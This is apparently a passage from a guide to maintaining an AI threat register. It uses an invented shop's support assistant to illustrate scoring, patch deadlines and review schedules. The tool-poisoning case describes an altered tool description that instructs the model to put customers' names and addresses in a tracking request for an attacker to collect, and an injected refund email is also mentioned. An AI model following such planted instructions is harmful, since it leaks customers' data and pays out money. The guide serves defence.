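|---|---|---|
| Threat | The assistant misreads an email and refunds the wrong order | Unchanged |
| Catalogue entries | LLM06 | LLM03:2026 Excessive Agency (was LLM06:2025) |
| Owner | Head of support systems | Unchanged |
| Score | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Reason and source | None | Renumbered in OWASP's edition of 3 August 2026; no change to the threat or controls |

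A company with hundreds of rows will want to automate this, but a simple find-and-replace can assign the wrong numbers. Suppose the labels have no years, and a program changes the eight affected numbers one at a time, in order. A Supply Chain row starts as LLM03 and correctly becomes LLM04. Later rules then change it to LLM05, LLM10 and finally LLM06, which puts it under Unbounded Consumption. Adding ":2025" to every old label first prevents this, because each rule then matches only labels that the program hasn't yet changed.

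#### Why the score stays the same

Excessive Agency's rise in the OWASP ranking doesn't by itself justify raising the likelihood of SA-02 from 3 to 4, because the ranking reflects the concerns and recorded failures of a whole industry, while SA-02 covers one refund tool. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) links the rise to the damage that agents are now doing, but OWASP's announcement didn't change the refund tool or the emails that customers send it.

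The opposite mistake, lowering a score because a risk fell in the ranking, is probably more dangerous. Improper Output Handling fell from fifth to tenth, and a team that lowered its scores to match would give less attention to a staff console that was just as exposed as before.

A new edition can still lead to a new score if the team learns something from it about its own system. For example, if the shop reviews its refund code because of the wider Misinformation entry and finds that the code never checks the delivery date, it should raise the likelihood score for a mistaken refund. The reason field would name the missing check, and OWASP's edition would be the source that prompted the review.

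### Case two: ATLAS adds a technique for poisoned tools

Suppose a monthly ATLAS release adds a technique in which an attacker tampers with a tool that an agent uses. OWASP describes a version of this attack in the document for its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). The attacker uses invisible characters to hide instructions in a tool's description, and the model may then send out private files through the tool's ordinary inputs.

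The shop's classification is "catalogue revision", and the inventory shows two tools. The shop wrote the refund tool itself. The delivery company runs the parcel-tracking tool, and the shop's code fetches its description from the company's server at the start of every session. The path looks like this:

1. An attacker breaks into the delivery company's server and adds a sentence to the tool's description. It tells the model to put the customer's name and address in the order reference "for verification".
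2. The shop's code fetches the description and adds it to the model's input, along with the system prompt and the email.
3. A customer asks where a parcel is. The model calls the tracking tool with the name and address in the reference field.
4. The delivery company's server receives the request, and the attacker copies the data.

None of the existing controls applies. The email filter doesn't scan tool descriptions, and the refund checks cover only refunds. The customer gets a correct answer about the parcel, so they may not complain.

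Before adding a row, the shop should check whether an existing row already covers the threat. SA-04 also involves instructions that the model should not have followed, but the attacker's route to the model, the harm and the controls that would prevent it are all different, so this is a new threat.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | No row | SA-09 |
| Threat | – | An altered tool description makes the assistant send customers' addresses to an outsider |
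| Path | – | Delivery company's server, then tool description, then model input, then tracking request |
| Catalogue entries | – | The ATLAS technique, by identifier and release; LLM04:2026 Supply Chain; LLM02:2026 Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| Owner | – | Head of support systems |
| Score | – | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| Controls | – | None yet; approved copy of the description and a check on the reference field planned |
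| Reason and source | – | Path found while reviewing the ATLAS release; tracking tool confirmed in the inventory |

The likelihood is 2 because an attacker would first have to break into the delivery company or work there. The impact is 4 because the leak could continue for weeks and affect every customer who asks about a parcel. The shop shouldn't base either number on MITRE's maturity level, because it can learn little from that level about the delivery company's security.

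Both planned controls are ordinary code. The shop can store a copy of the description that a person has read, and refuse to run the tool if the description changes. It can also fill in the reference from its order database, so that the model has no free text to send. The second control is stronger, because it works even if the reader missed an invisible instruction. The score stays at 8 until staff have tested both controls. The likelihood can then fall to 1 and the score to 4.

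### Case three: a flaw notice names the policy store

CERT.hr published a notice about CVE-2026-26190, a flaw in Milvus that left a management port open without a login. The notice covers version 2.6.8, which the shop's policy store runs on. Checking the inventory for that version takes a minute.

The register already covers this threat in row SA-06, which describes how an outsider could alter the policy passages and so change what the assistant tells customers. The shop rated its likelihood as 2 because it assumed that anyone who reached the database would need a password.

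A staff member tries to connect to the port from several places. The connection fails from the public internet but works from the shop's guest Wi-Fi, which any visitor to the warehouse can use, so the likelihood rises to 4. The software hasn't changed since last week, but the old score depended on a password check that the attacker could avoid.

| Field | Before the notice | After the test | After the repair |
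|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entries | LLM09:2026; LLM05:2026 | The same, plus CVE-2026-26190 | The same |
| Score | 2 × 3 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Controls | Database password | Password doesn't protect the management port | Port closed; Milvus 2.6.10 installed; password changed |
| Owner | Head of support systems | Head of support systems, with a named engineer for the repair | Head of support systems |
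| Reason and source | Original threat model | CERT.hr notice; port open from guest Wi-Fi | Same test repeated from each place, and the port no longer answered |

The engineer closes the port first, because that takes less time than an update and removes the immediate danger. After updating, the shop has to find out whether anyone used the flaw. It can compare the stored policy passages with the original documents. It should also change the credentials, because someone could have copied them through the open port.

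The shop didn't include the published severity of 9.8 in its score because that number describes how bad the flaw is in general, for an installation that an attacker can reach. If the port had accepted connections only from the server itself, the shop would still have needed the update, but a likelihood of 4 would have been hard to justify.

The score ends at its original value. The row should include the reason, because someone who looked only at the number would think nothing had happened.

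### The trouble with multiplying the scores

After the Milvus repair, the scores in the shop's register are 12 for the injected refund (SA-04), 8 for the poisoned tool (SA-09), and 6 each for the policy store and the misread email. The arithmetic behind this order is weak, though the order itself looks reasonable.

Scores from 1 to 5 are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distance between them. On the shop's scale, a likelihood of 4 means 50% and a likelihood of 2 means 5%, so the first is ten times as high. Multiplying the scores treats the steps as equal, so a 4 counts for only twice as much as a 2.

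The shop can see the effect by multiplying the typical values instead, which gives an expected yearly loss.

| Threat | Likelihood × impact | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Injected refund (SA-04) | 4 × 3 = 12 | 50% of £10,000 = £5,000 |
| Poisoned tool (SA-09) | 2 × 4 = 8 | 5% of £100,000 = £5,000 |
| A rare disaster | 1 × 5 = 5 | 1% of £1,000,000 = £10,000 |

The threat with the lowest score has the highest expected loss. The first two have the same expected loss, although one scores 50% higher than the other. These results depend on the values in the shop's scale, but a reader can't tell from "12" alone which scale the scorer had in mind.

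Adding the scores is one alternative. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, does this in a draft system for rating jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the system rates four features from zero to three, grouped under severity and likelihood, and adds the ratings. The forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the system before then.

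Adding the scores gives the right order if every step on both scales multiplies the real quantity by the same factor, such as ten. The shop's impact scale works like that, but its likelihood scale doesn't. Whether the shop adds or multiplies can also change which threat ranks higher. A threat scored 5 and 1 ranks below one scored 2 and 3 if the shop multiplies (5 against 6), but above it if the shop adds (6 against 5).

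SP 800-30 offers a table as another option. The organisation can decide the risk level for each combination of likelihood and impact, and the assessor looks it up. NIST's example table rates a very likely event with very low impact as very low risk and a very unlikely event with very high impact as low risk, whereas multiplying likelihood by impact would give both a score of 5.

For a register with a few dozen rows, likelihood times impact is good enough to decide what to discuss first. But a low score is a poor reason to ignore a row, so the shop should look at every row with an impact of 5, however low its likelihood. It should also estimate the loss in pounds before it spends a lot of money on a control. It shouldn't add up the scores of several rows, or report that its average risk fell from 9 to 8.

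### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

AIVSS is a more elaborate method for scoring flaws in agents. Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. *AI Security*, a guide by the security company Spektion, says that AIVSS was still at that version in mid-2026 and calls it early-stage.

OWASP's reasoning is that the same flaw does more damage in an agent that can act on it. The calculation starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds part of the gap between that score and 10:

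uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

Each factor is a feature of the agent that scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are using the flaw, 0.97 if working exploit code or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if neither is true. OWASP's default is 0.97, partly because an attack written in plain language takes little work to use. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones the team has validated.

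The shop could rate its assistant for SA-04 as follows.

| Factor | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1.0 | It pays refunds up to £50 without a person |
| Tools | 0.5 | It can make payments, within narrow limits |
| Language | 1.0 | The wording of an email can lead directly to a refund |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses a few kinds of data, such as orders and policies |
| Unpredictability | 0.5 | Its output varies, but code checks each payment |
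| Opacity | 0.5 | The shop logs tool calls but can't fully trace the model's reasons |
| Memory | 1.0 | Its notes last between sessions |
| Changing identity | 0.0 | It always uses the same account |
| Work with other agents | 0.0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0.0 | It can't alter its tools or code |
| **Sum** | **5.0** | |

Suppose the assessor gives the flaw a CVSS score of 5.3, as OWASP does in its example of a flaw that any ordinary user can trigger and that does limited damage to data. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 2.28, which brings the total to 7.58. The final score is 7.6 with weak controls, which is in OWASP's High band (7.0 to 8.9). It is 6.3 with partial controls and 5.1 with strong ones, both Medium.

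Those two bands are the useful part of the result. OWASP tells assessors to go by the band and treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal, and it warns against averaging scores across findings because they are ordinal. Yet the formula itself averages ten ordinal ratings. It also weights every factor equally, although for a refund tool autonomy surely matters more than whether the agent works with others.

This has odd effects. If a person approved every refund, the shop's autonomy rating would fall from 1 to 0, but the score before mitigation would fall only from 7.6 to 7.1, which is still High. The shop might then count the same approval again as a strong mitigation, which would lower the score to 4.8. Strong mitigation also limits any score to 6.7, so a flaw with validated controls can never be High, however much damage it could do. OWASP says it will adjust the provisional value of 0.67 as organisations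 report their results.

The scores also cluster near the top of the scale. In OWASP's ten worked examples, all with weak controls, seven findings are rated Critical and three High. Under CVSS alone, three would be Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. The higher ratings may be fair for badly protected agents, but a team with seven Critical findings still has to decide which to address first.

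The method does help show what needs fixing. In one of OWASP's examples, a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 reaches 7.1 because of what the agent can do. OWASP advises the owner of such an agent to reduce its autonomy, memory or access to tools, since a patch alone would make little difference. The ten ratings are a reasonable checklist for deciding what to fix, even if nobody calculates the total.

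The shop shouldn't put an AIVSS score in the same column as likelihood times impact. Its register also covers the payroll software, which AIVSS doesn't apply to, and 7.6 out of 10 can't be compared with 12 out of 25. It can keep the AIVSS result in the notes for an agent's row. It has to check which version of CVSS a flaw notice uses, because OWASP says scores from version 3.1 don't work in the AIVSS formula. OWASP is also drafting a companion method based on decision trees, in which the assessor answers a series of questions that lead to an action instead of a number.

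### Common failures

#### Ten entries, ten rows

The quickest way to start a register is to copy in the ten OWASP entries and score each one, but this makes the register look complete before its rows are specific enough to use. A row that says only "Prompt Injection" doesn't describe an attack path, so nobody can test it. It also covers everything with a model in it, including the support assistant and the contract summariser, so no single person can own it and no single score fits. People then tend to base the score on the entry's OWASP rank, because the row contains nothing else to go on.

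The OWASP list works better as a set of questions to ask about each system. A good row in the register describes something a tester could try right away. SA-04 meets this standard because a tester can send the email and see whether the money is transferred.

#### One threat, several rows

A team that follows several catalogues may add a new row for the same attack each time a catalogue describes it. The injected refund could appear as LLM01:2026, as ASI01 from the agentic list and as AML.T0051 from ATLAS. The shop would then have three rows, each with a score of 12 and perhaps a different owner. One owner might close their row after improving the refund checks while the other two kept reporting the threat as open.

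Duplicates can come from a single publisher. OWASP's AIVSS document lists ten agent risks, but their names and order differ from those in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Cascading Failures, for example, is third in AIVSS and eighth in the Top 10. OWASP's crosswalk can help a team find such overlaps, but importing every link as a row would make the register too long to use.

Two rows describe the same threat if they concern the same system, path and harm. The team should merge them and keep all the labels in one field. A shared label alone isn't enough reason to merge rows. SA-04 and SA-09 could both carry a prompt injection label, but merging them would hide the fact that the refund checks don't protect the tracking tool.

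#### No inventory

Without an inventory, step 3 means emailing people to ask whether anybody uses Milvus. Some people won't reply, and the person who installed it may have left. OWASP lists the lack of an authoritative tool inventory as one cause of tool misuse, and recommends recording each tool's capabilities, permissions and usage policies.

Inventories also tend to leave out the AI that staff use internally. Strategize Your Career points out that the OWASP risks apply to coding assistants as much as to customer-facing chatbots. A company that listed only its support assistant would mark an advisory about a coding assistant "not applicable", even though its developers were using that product.

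A team with no inventory can begin with its invoices, its list of issued credentials and the software packages in its code. The first version will have gaps, so for the first few months the team will often have to record "unknown" when it checks whether an advisory applies. Each "unknown" also shows the team which part of the inventory to fill in next.

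## How quickly should an update trigger a review?

The invented shop has to review row SA-04 of its threat register by 1 December 2026. If it had left all its reading until then, it would have read OWASP's 3 August edition 120 days after publication. That delay doesn't appear to break any deadline set by OWASP, MITRE or NIST.

NIST's guidance comes closest to an answer. Under RA-3, the risk assessment control in its SP 800-53 catalogue, an organisation updates its assessment at a frequency it chooses, or when the system or its surroundings change significantly. In the draft Cyber AI Profile, Megas and colleagues want organisations to re-evaluate their risk tolerance for AI "on a frequent basis", but they give no interval. Risk tolerance is also broader than a register, because it concerns how much risk the leadership will accept. The last step of OWASP's COMPASS method is to repeat the assessment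 as threats change, again with no set date.

The omission is understandable, since the same documents serve banks and two-person charities. But a company that wants a specific timeframe has to look elsewhere or work one out.

### What binding and certifiable rules require

ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, its counterpart for AI, have almost the same rule in clause 8.2. A certified organisation must assess its risks at planned intervals and when it proposes or undergoes significant changes. Neither standard specifies the interval, but certification auditors normally visit every year, so a company would find it hard to defend an interval longer than a year.

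Auditors check whether a company follows its own plan. A company that does four reviews a year meets its plan if it promised four, but not if it promised monthly reviews. The standards also leave open whether a new OWASP edition is a "significant change", since it changes nothing in the company's systems. The safest course is to state in the written procedure which publications count as one.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risk as a continuous process, with regular and systematic review throughout the system's life. It gives no interval either. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into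 regulated products, such as medical devices. A shop's support assistant is probably in neither category.

#### CISA's deadlines

Actual numbers of days come from CISA, which keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list. On 10 June 2026 CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which tells federal civilian agencies how soon to fix a flaw. It depends on four questions:

- Is the flaw on the KEV list?
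- Can strangers reach the affected system over a public network?
- Can an attacker automate the attack?
- Does a successful attack give total control, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all sixteen combinations of answers, which reduce to five rows.

| Factors present | Time to fix |
|---|---|
| KEV listing and total control, plus at least one of the others | 3 days, with a check for intruders |
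| Any other three | 3 days |
| KEV listing alone, or any two except automation with total control | 14 days |
| Public exposure alone, automation alone, or automation with total control | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none | At the next major upgrade |

The shop's time limit for the Milvus flaw in its policy store can depend on whether guest Wi-Fi counts as a public network, because the port was open to the guest Wi-Fi but closed to the internet. Suppose the flaw isn't on the KEV list, and the shop judges that an attacker could automate the attack and take total control. The shop then has three days if guest Wi-Fi is a public network and 60 days if it isn't. Either reading is possible because CISA's definition mentions the internet only as an example, but the shop should take the shorter limit because any visitor to the warehouse can use that Wi-Fi.

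The time limit can also change while the work is under way. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, a post on a law firm's blog, notes that taking a system off the internet can move it into a row with a longer time limit. The shop's engineer did something similar by closing the port before installing the update.

Agencies must follow the full table from 7 December 2026. The directive doesn't bind private companies, but it affects some of them through FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US government use. FedRAMP (2026) is making matching rules compulsory from the same day and will withdraw certification from services that don't follow them after 7 March 2027. It tells providers to assume that attackers can automate attacks on a flaw unless they have evidence otherwise. This is a sensible default for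 anyone, because a small team can rarely work this out itself. FedRAMP also reminds providers that the limits are maximums.

#### Are three days realistic?

Federal patching deadlines used to average two to three weeks. In Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), Chris Butera of CISA said that CISA chose a three-day deadline over a 24-hour one because it thought agencies could meet it. When CISA tried the rules on one agency's flaws, 1% needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next system update. CISA didn't name the agency, and one with more systems on the internet could have a much larger share of urgent flaws.

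Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV list, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline yet. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a standard that every organisation must meet. It also notes that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them.

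The directive is also limited by its focus on systems at the edge of a network, which CISA chose because attackers who get inside mostly use valid passwords and weak settings. Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026) reports that CISA considers those problems better suited to stricter settings, divided networks and stronger logins. An injected refund is a similar problem because the assistant pays it with the shop's own valid credential, so no patching deadline would have prevented it.

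### How fast attackers move

Google's security company Mandiant studied 138 flaws from 2023 that it knew attackers had exploited. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) reports an average of five days from patch to exploitation, down from 32 in Mandiant's previous study. Attackers had exploited 97 of the flaws before a patch existed. The average depends heavily on Mandiant's decision to leave out 15 outliers, which would have raised it to 47 days. The sample also excludes flaws that nobody exploited, so it can't show how likely an attack on a given flaw is.

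Three cases from autumn 2026 are more recent, though they are single cases and all of them made the news because they were serious.

The first concerned PHP, a programming language that runs up to 70% of websites. Its maintainers released a patch for two critical flaws on 21 October. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes the head of Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. He said Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

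Those were attempts, and two days after the patch the security company CrowdStrike had still seen no successful attack, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. CrowdStrike explained that an attacker has to adapt the published code to each target's version of PHP and the software around it. Attackers can therefore start trying within an hour and still need days to succeed, which gives a team that reacts the same day a fair chance. CISA added the flaws to the KEV list on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October, eight days after the patch.

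The second case left no such chance, because attackers combined three flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to company networks, before Ivanti had fixed them. Such flaws are called zero-days. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA listed two of the flaws on the same Friday, giving agencies three days to fix one and two weeks to fix the other. The security company Rapid7 warned that the intruders' activity could evade Ivanti's own checking tool. Customers couldn't rely on a clean result from the tool, so they had to look for intruders themselves after patching.

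The third was slower. Cisco published an advisory on a flaw in Expressway, its gateway for calls and meetings, on 21 October. CISA added the flaw to the KEV list only on 20 November, after reports of attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Cisco Expressway Flaw Exploited in Attacks*. A customer who acted on Cisco's notice could have started up to 30 days earlier than one who waited for the list. A KEV listing is a good reason to hurry, but customers should not have waited for one. Under CISA's own table, an internet-facing Expressway would have needed a fix within 14 days at most even without a listing, because the flaw gave total control.

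None of these products is AI software. CISA says AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. That forecast is about attackers' tools and applies to every kind of target. The OpenClaw dates tell us little about how quickly AI products are attacked, because researchers demonstrated that flaw and the dates don't show how soon criminals used it.

Prompt injection often has no patch date to count from. When a researcher publishes a new way to word or hide an instruction, anyone can paste it into an email the same day. It may not work on the shop's assistant, but the shop can test it as quickly as an attacker can.

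### The delay from a fixed schedule

Suppose updates arrive evenly through the year and a company looks at them only on fixed dates. Some arrive the day before a review and some the day after, so the average wait is half the interval:

average wait = review interval ÷ 2

This gives about 15 days for monthly reviews, 46 for quarterly reviews and 183 for annual ones. The longest wait is twice as long.

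OWASP's publishing schedule adds a further delay. Its last two editions were about 21 months apart, so a new kind of attack that emerged at a random time between them would have taken about 320 days on average to appear in the next edition, assuming OWASP included it. The table shows the sum of the two average delays.

| Source | Average wait for publication | Total with monthly reviews | Total with quarterly reviews | Total with annual reviews |
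|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10, every 21 months | 320 days | 335 days | 366 days | 503 days |
| OWASP exploit round-ups, every quarter | 46 days | 61 days | 92 days | 229 days |
| MITRE ATLAS, every month | 15 days | 30 days | 61 days | 198 days |

These figures are too low because they leave out the time a publisher needs to hear about an attack, check it and write it up, but they are good enough to compare choices. Reading a faster source shortens the delay far more than checking a slow one more often. A company that reads only the OWASP list and moves from quarterly to monthly reviews cuts its average delay from 366 days to 335, about 8%. If it keeps its quarterly reviews and starts reading ATLAS, the delay falls to 61 days.

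The half-interval rule also assumes that the review date has nothing to do with the publication date. That assumption no longer holds if a company starts a short review whenever an update is published. Somebody then has to watch for new releases, though a program can do this for ATLAS and the KEV list.

### A schedule with a reason for each limit

The following schedule is based on CISA's limits, the evidence on attackers' speed and the delays above. It is meant for a company about the size of the shop, and no standard prescribes it.

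| Event | First look | Result due |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers are using a flaw in a component the company runs | Same day, weekends included | Fixed or disconnected within 3 days if strangers can reach it, otherwise 14 |
| A flaw in such a component, with no known attacks | 2 working days | Fixed within the limit in CISA's table |
| A demonstrated attack technique that fits one of the company's systems | 5 working days | Controls tested and row updated within 2 weeks |
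| A new edition of a risk list | 1 week, for renumbered entries | Full comparison within 4 weeks |
| New guidance | Next full review | Decision recorded at that review |
| No event | – | Full review every quarter for systems that can act or that read strangers' text, every year for the rest |

#### Flaws under attack

The same-day limit follows from the PHP case, where attempts multiplied within an hour. The first check can be short because it only has to establish whether the company runs the affected version and whether outsiders can reach it. CISA's guidance for agencies is stricter. According to Inside Privacy's summary, an agency should identify the most dangerous flaws within two hours of a KEV listing, secure evidence and apply critical patches within 24 hours, and have a report on any break-in after 48 to 72 hours. A company without night staff can't meet hourly deadlines, but it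 can usually meet the same-day limit.

Weekends have to count towards the deadline. CISA listed both the Ivanti flaws and the Cisco flaw on a Friday, with three-day deadlines that fell on the following Monday. Under a rule of three working days, the shop would have finished on Wednesday, two days after those deadlines. If nobody can install a patch on a Saturday, somebody should at least be able to disconnect the component. The support assistant can be offline for two days while staff answer the emails.

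The company can rank flaws with no known attacks by their EPSS score, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Help Net Security reports that Thorsten Rosendahl of Cisco Talos recommends EPSS. NIST has also proposed a measure called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities, which estimates whether somebody has already exploited a flaw. Both measures help the company decide what to work on first but, like the KEV list, they don't cover software the company wrote itself.

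#### Techniques, editions and guidance

An attack technique needs more thought than a flaw notice and usually has no patch. Somebody has to trace its path through the threat model and try the attack, so the table allows five working days. That limit has the weakest support of any in the schedule, and no evidence shows that five days is safer than ten. It is short enough that the task isn't forgotten, and long enough for the one person who knows the refund code to return from a few days' leave.

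An event should move to the same-day row if criminals are already using the technique against similar systems and it could cause the shop's assistant to lose money. If a test of the technique succeeds against the shop's controls, the shop should switch off the affected tool that day, even if the review is due later.

An organisation can wait weeks to review a new edition of the OWASP list, because its publication doesn't make any system less safe. The publisher already takes an average of 320 days, so four more weeks add less than a tenth to the total delay. Renumbering is the exception, because an old "LLM06" label can mislead people straight away. Updating the labels therefore comes first, followed by the slower search for missing threats.

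A review prompted by new guidance can wait even longer, unless a contract or regulator refers to that guidance. A company that rebuilds its controls around each draft, such as the Cyber AI Profile, will do the work twice.

The full review is meant to catch whatever the triggers missed. A control can stop working without any announcement, such as when a new employee approves refunds without reading them. A quarterly review matches the schedule of OWASP's round-ups, so the team can check recent cases against the register's rows at the same time. A tool that drafts marketing copy but can't send it anywhere needs a full review less often.

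### Changes inside the company

Most of the danger in an LLM application comes from the organisation's own decisions. The shop's assistant gained its biggest risk on the day a developer connected the refund tool, and the shop could not have learned about that from any outside publication.

ISO's clause covers changes that an organisation *proposes*, which is the right time to check them. The shop controls when it releases its own software, though not when a flaw becomes public, so it can review a change before release and reduce the waiting time to zero. Four kinds of change should trigger a review.

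| Change | Example at the shop | What to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The provider retires the version the shop uses | Repeat the injection and refund tests, since the new model may follow instructions that the old one ignored |
| New tool | The assistant can now change a delivery address | Trace every path from outside text to the new tool, and add a row if one leads to harm |
| New permission | The limit for refunds without approval rises from £50 to £100 | Rescore SA-04 and check the total limit for each customer |
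| New data source | Staff load a second supplier's warranty terms | Check who can alter the documents and who can see them in an answer |

The last two are easy to miss because a manager can often make the change in a settings page without a developer. A useful rule is that anyone who wants to issue the assistant a new credential, raise a limit or add a document collection must first give the number of the register row that covers the change. If no row covers it, the register has a gap.

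The review should cover only the rows whose path includes the changed part. A new warranty document doesn't affect the tracking tool, and a team that had to re-examine twenty rows for each new document would soon stop reporting new documents.

Network changes should also trigger a review. In CISA's table, public exposure alone can cut the limit for the same flaw from 60 days to three. If someone opens the policy store to the internet so that a contractor can work from home, a flaw notice that the shop had safely put off may immediately become urgent. Whoever approves the change should first search the advisory log for that component, as a developer should before installing a new program.

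Suppliers sometimes make changes without notice. The shop can detect an edit to the tracking tool's description by comparing it with the approved copy, but a provider may also change a rented model without changing its name. To detect that, the shop can run the same small set of test emails every week and compare the results. Model output varies anyway, so one different answer is weak evidence of a change, but a test email that had failed to fool the model for months and now succeeds half the time warrants a review.

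### What faster review costs

The argument for reviewing every notice quickly is that nobody knows in advance which one will matter. Reading a notice takes minutes, and a missed flaw could cost the shop thousands of pounds. But there are many notices, and the people who read them also fix things, so time spent reading is time taken from fixing.

*CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, from 0dayNews, a small site that tracks the list, counted 75 KEV deadlines in the 60 days before 6 December 2026, or about 38 a month. The page still names the directive that CISA revoked in June, but its dates come from CISA's catalogue. The other numbers in the following estimate are assumptions, which a team should replace with its own figures after a month or two.

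| Task | Times a month | Time for each | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a KEV listing with the inventory | 38 | 5 minutes | 3.2 |
| Investigate a listing that matches | 2 | 2 hours | 4.0 |
| Read the changes in ATLAS | 1 | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| Test a technique that fits the system | 1 | 2 hours | 2.0 |
| Read OWASP's round-up | One every 3 months | 3 hours | 1.0 |
| Check a planned internal change | 3 | 1 hour | 3.0 |
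| **Total** | | | **14.7** |

That is about two working days a month, excluding repairs and the quarterly review. If the quarterly review covers twelve rows at an hour each, it adds four hours a month and brings the total to 18.7 hours. This is little for a large company, but more than a tenth of the working time of a company's only engineer.

The total depends most on how many listings match. Six matches instead of two would add eight hours. A program that compares the KEV list with the inventory would save the 3.2 hours in the first row, but the bigger benefit may be reducing alert fatigue. Under these assumptions, 36 of the 38 listings are irrelevant to the shop, and someone who closes 36 irrelevant notices a month may close the other two out of habit. If the program shows only the two that match, the engineer has a reason to read them, provided the inventory is right.

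A wider feed would increase the workload. If the shop also received 2,000 general CVE records a month, spending a minute on each would take 33 hours, more than twice as long as the rest of the work. A minute is also too short to assess a record properly.

Frequent reviews can also become shallow. Suppose the shop can spend 36 hours a year on scheduled reviews of its twelve rows, which is three hours for each row. It could review each row four times a year for 45 minutes or twelve times for 15 minutes. In 45 minutes an engineer can send a forged refund request, read the result and check the limits. In 15 minutes the engineer will probably reread the row, find it plausible and move the date forward. The register would look better maintained with monthly reviews, because every row would have been reviewed within 30 days, although nobody had tested a control all year.

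The shop can use the advisory log to check whether a review interval is wrong. If three scheduled reviews in a row included real tests and changed nothing, the shop can try a longer interval for that system. If reviews keep finding changes that are already weeks old, the interval is too long or, more likely, a trigger is missing. CISA will similarly reassess its own deadlines every fiscal year, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*.
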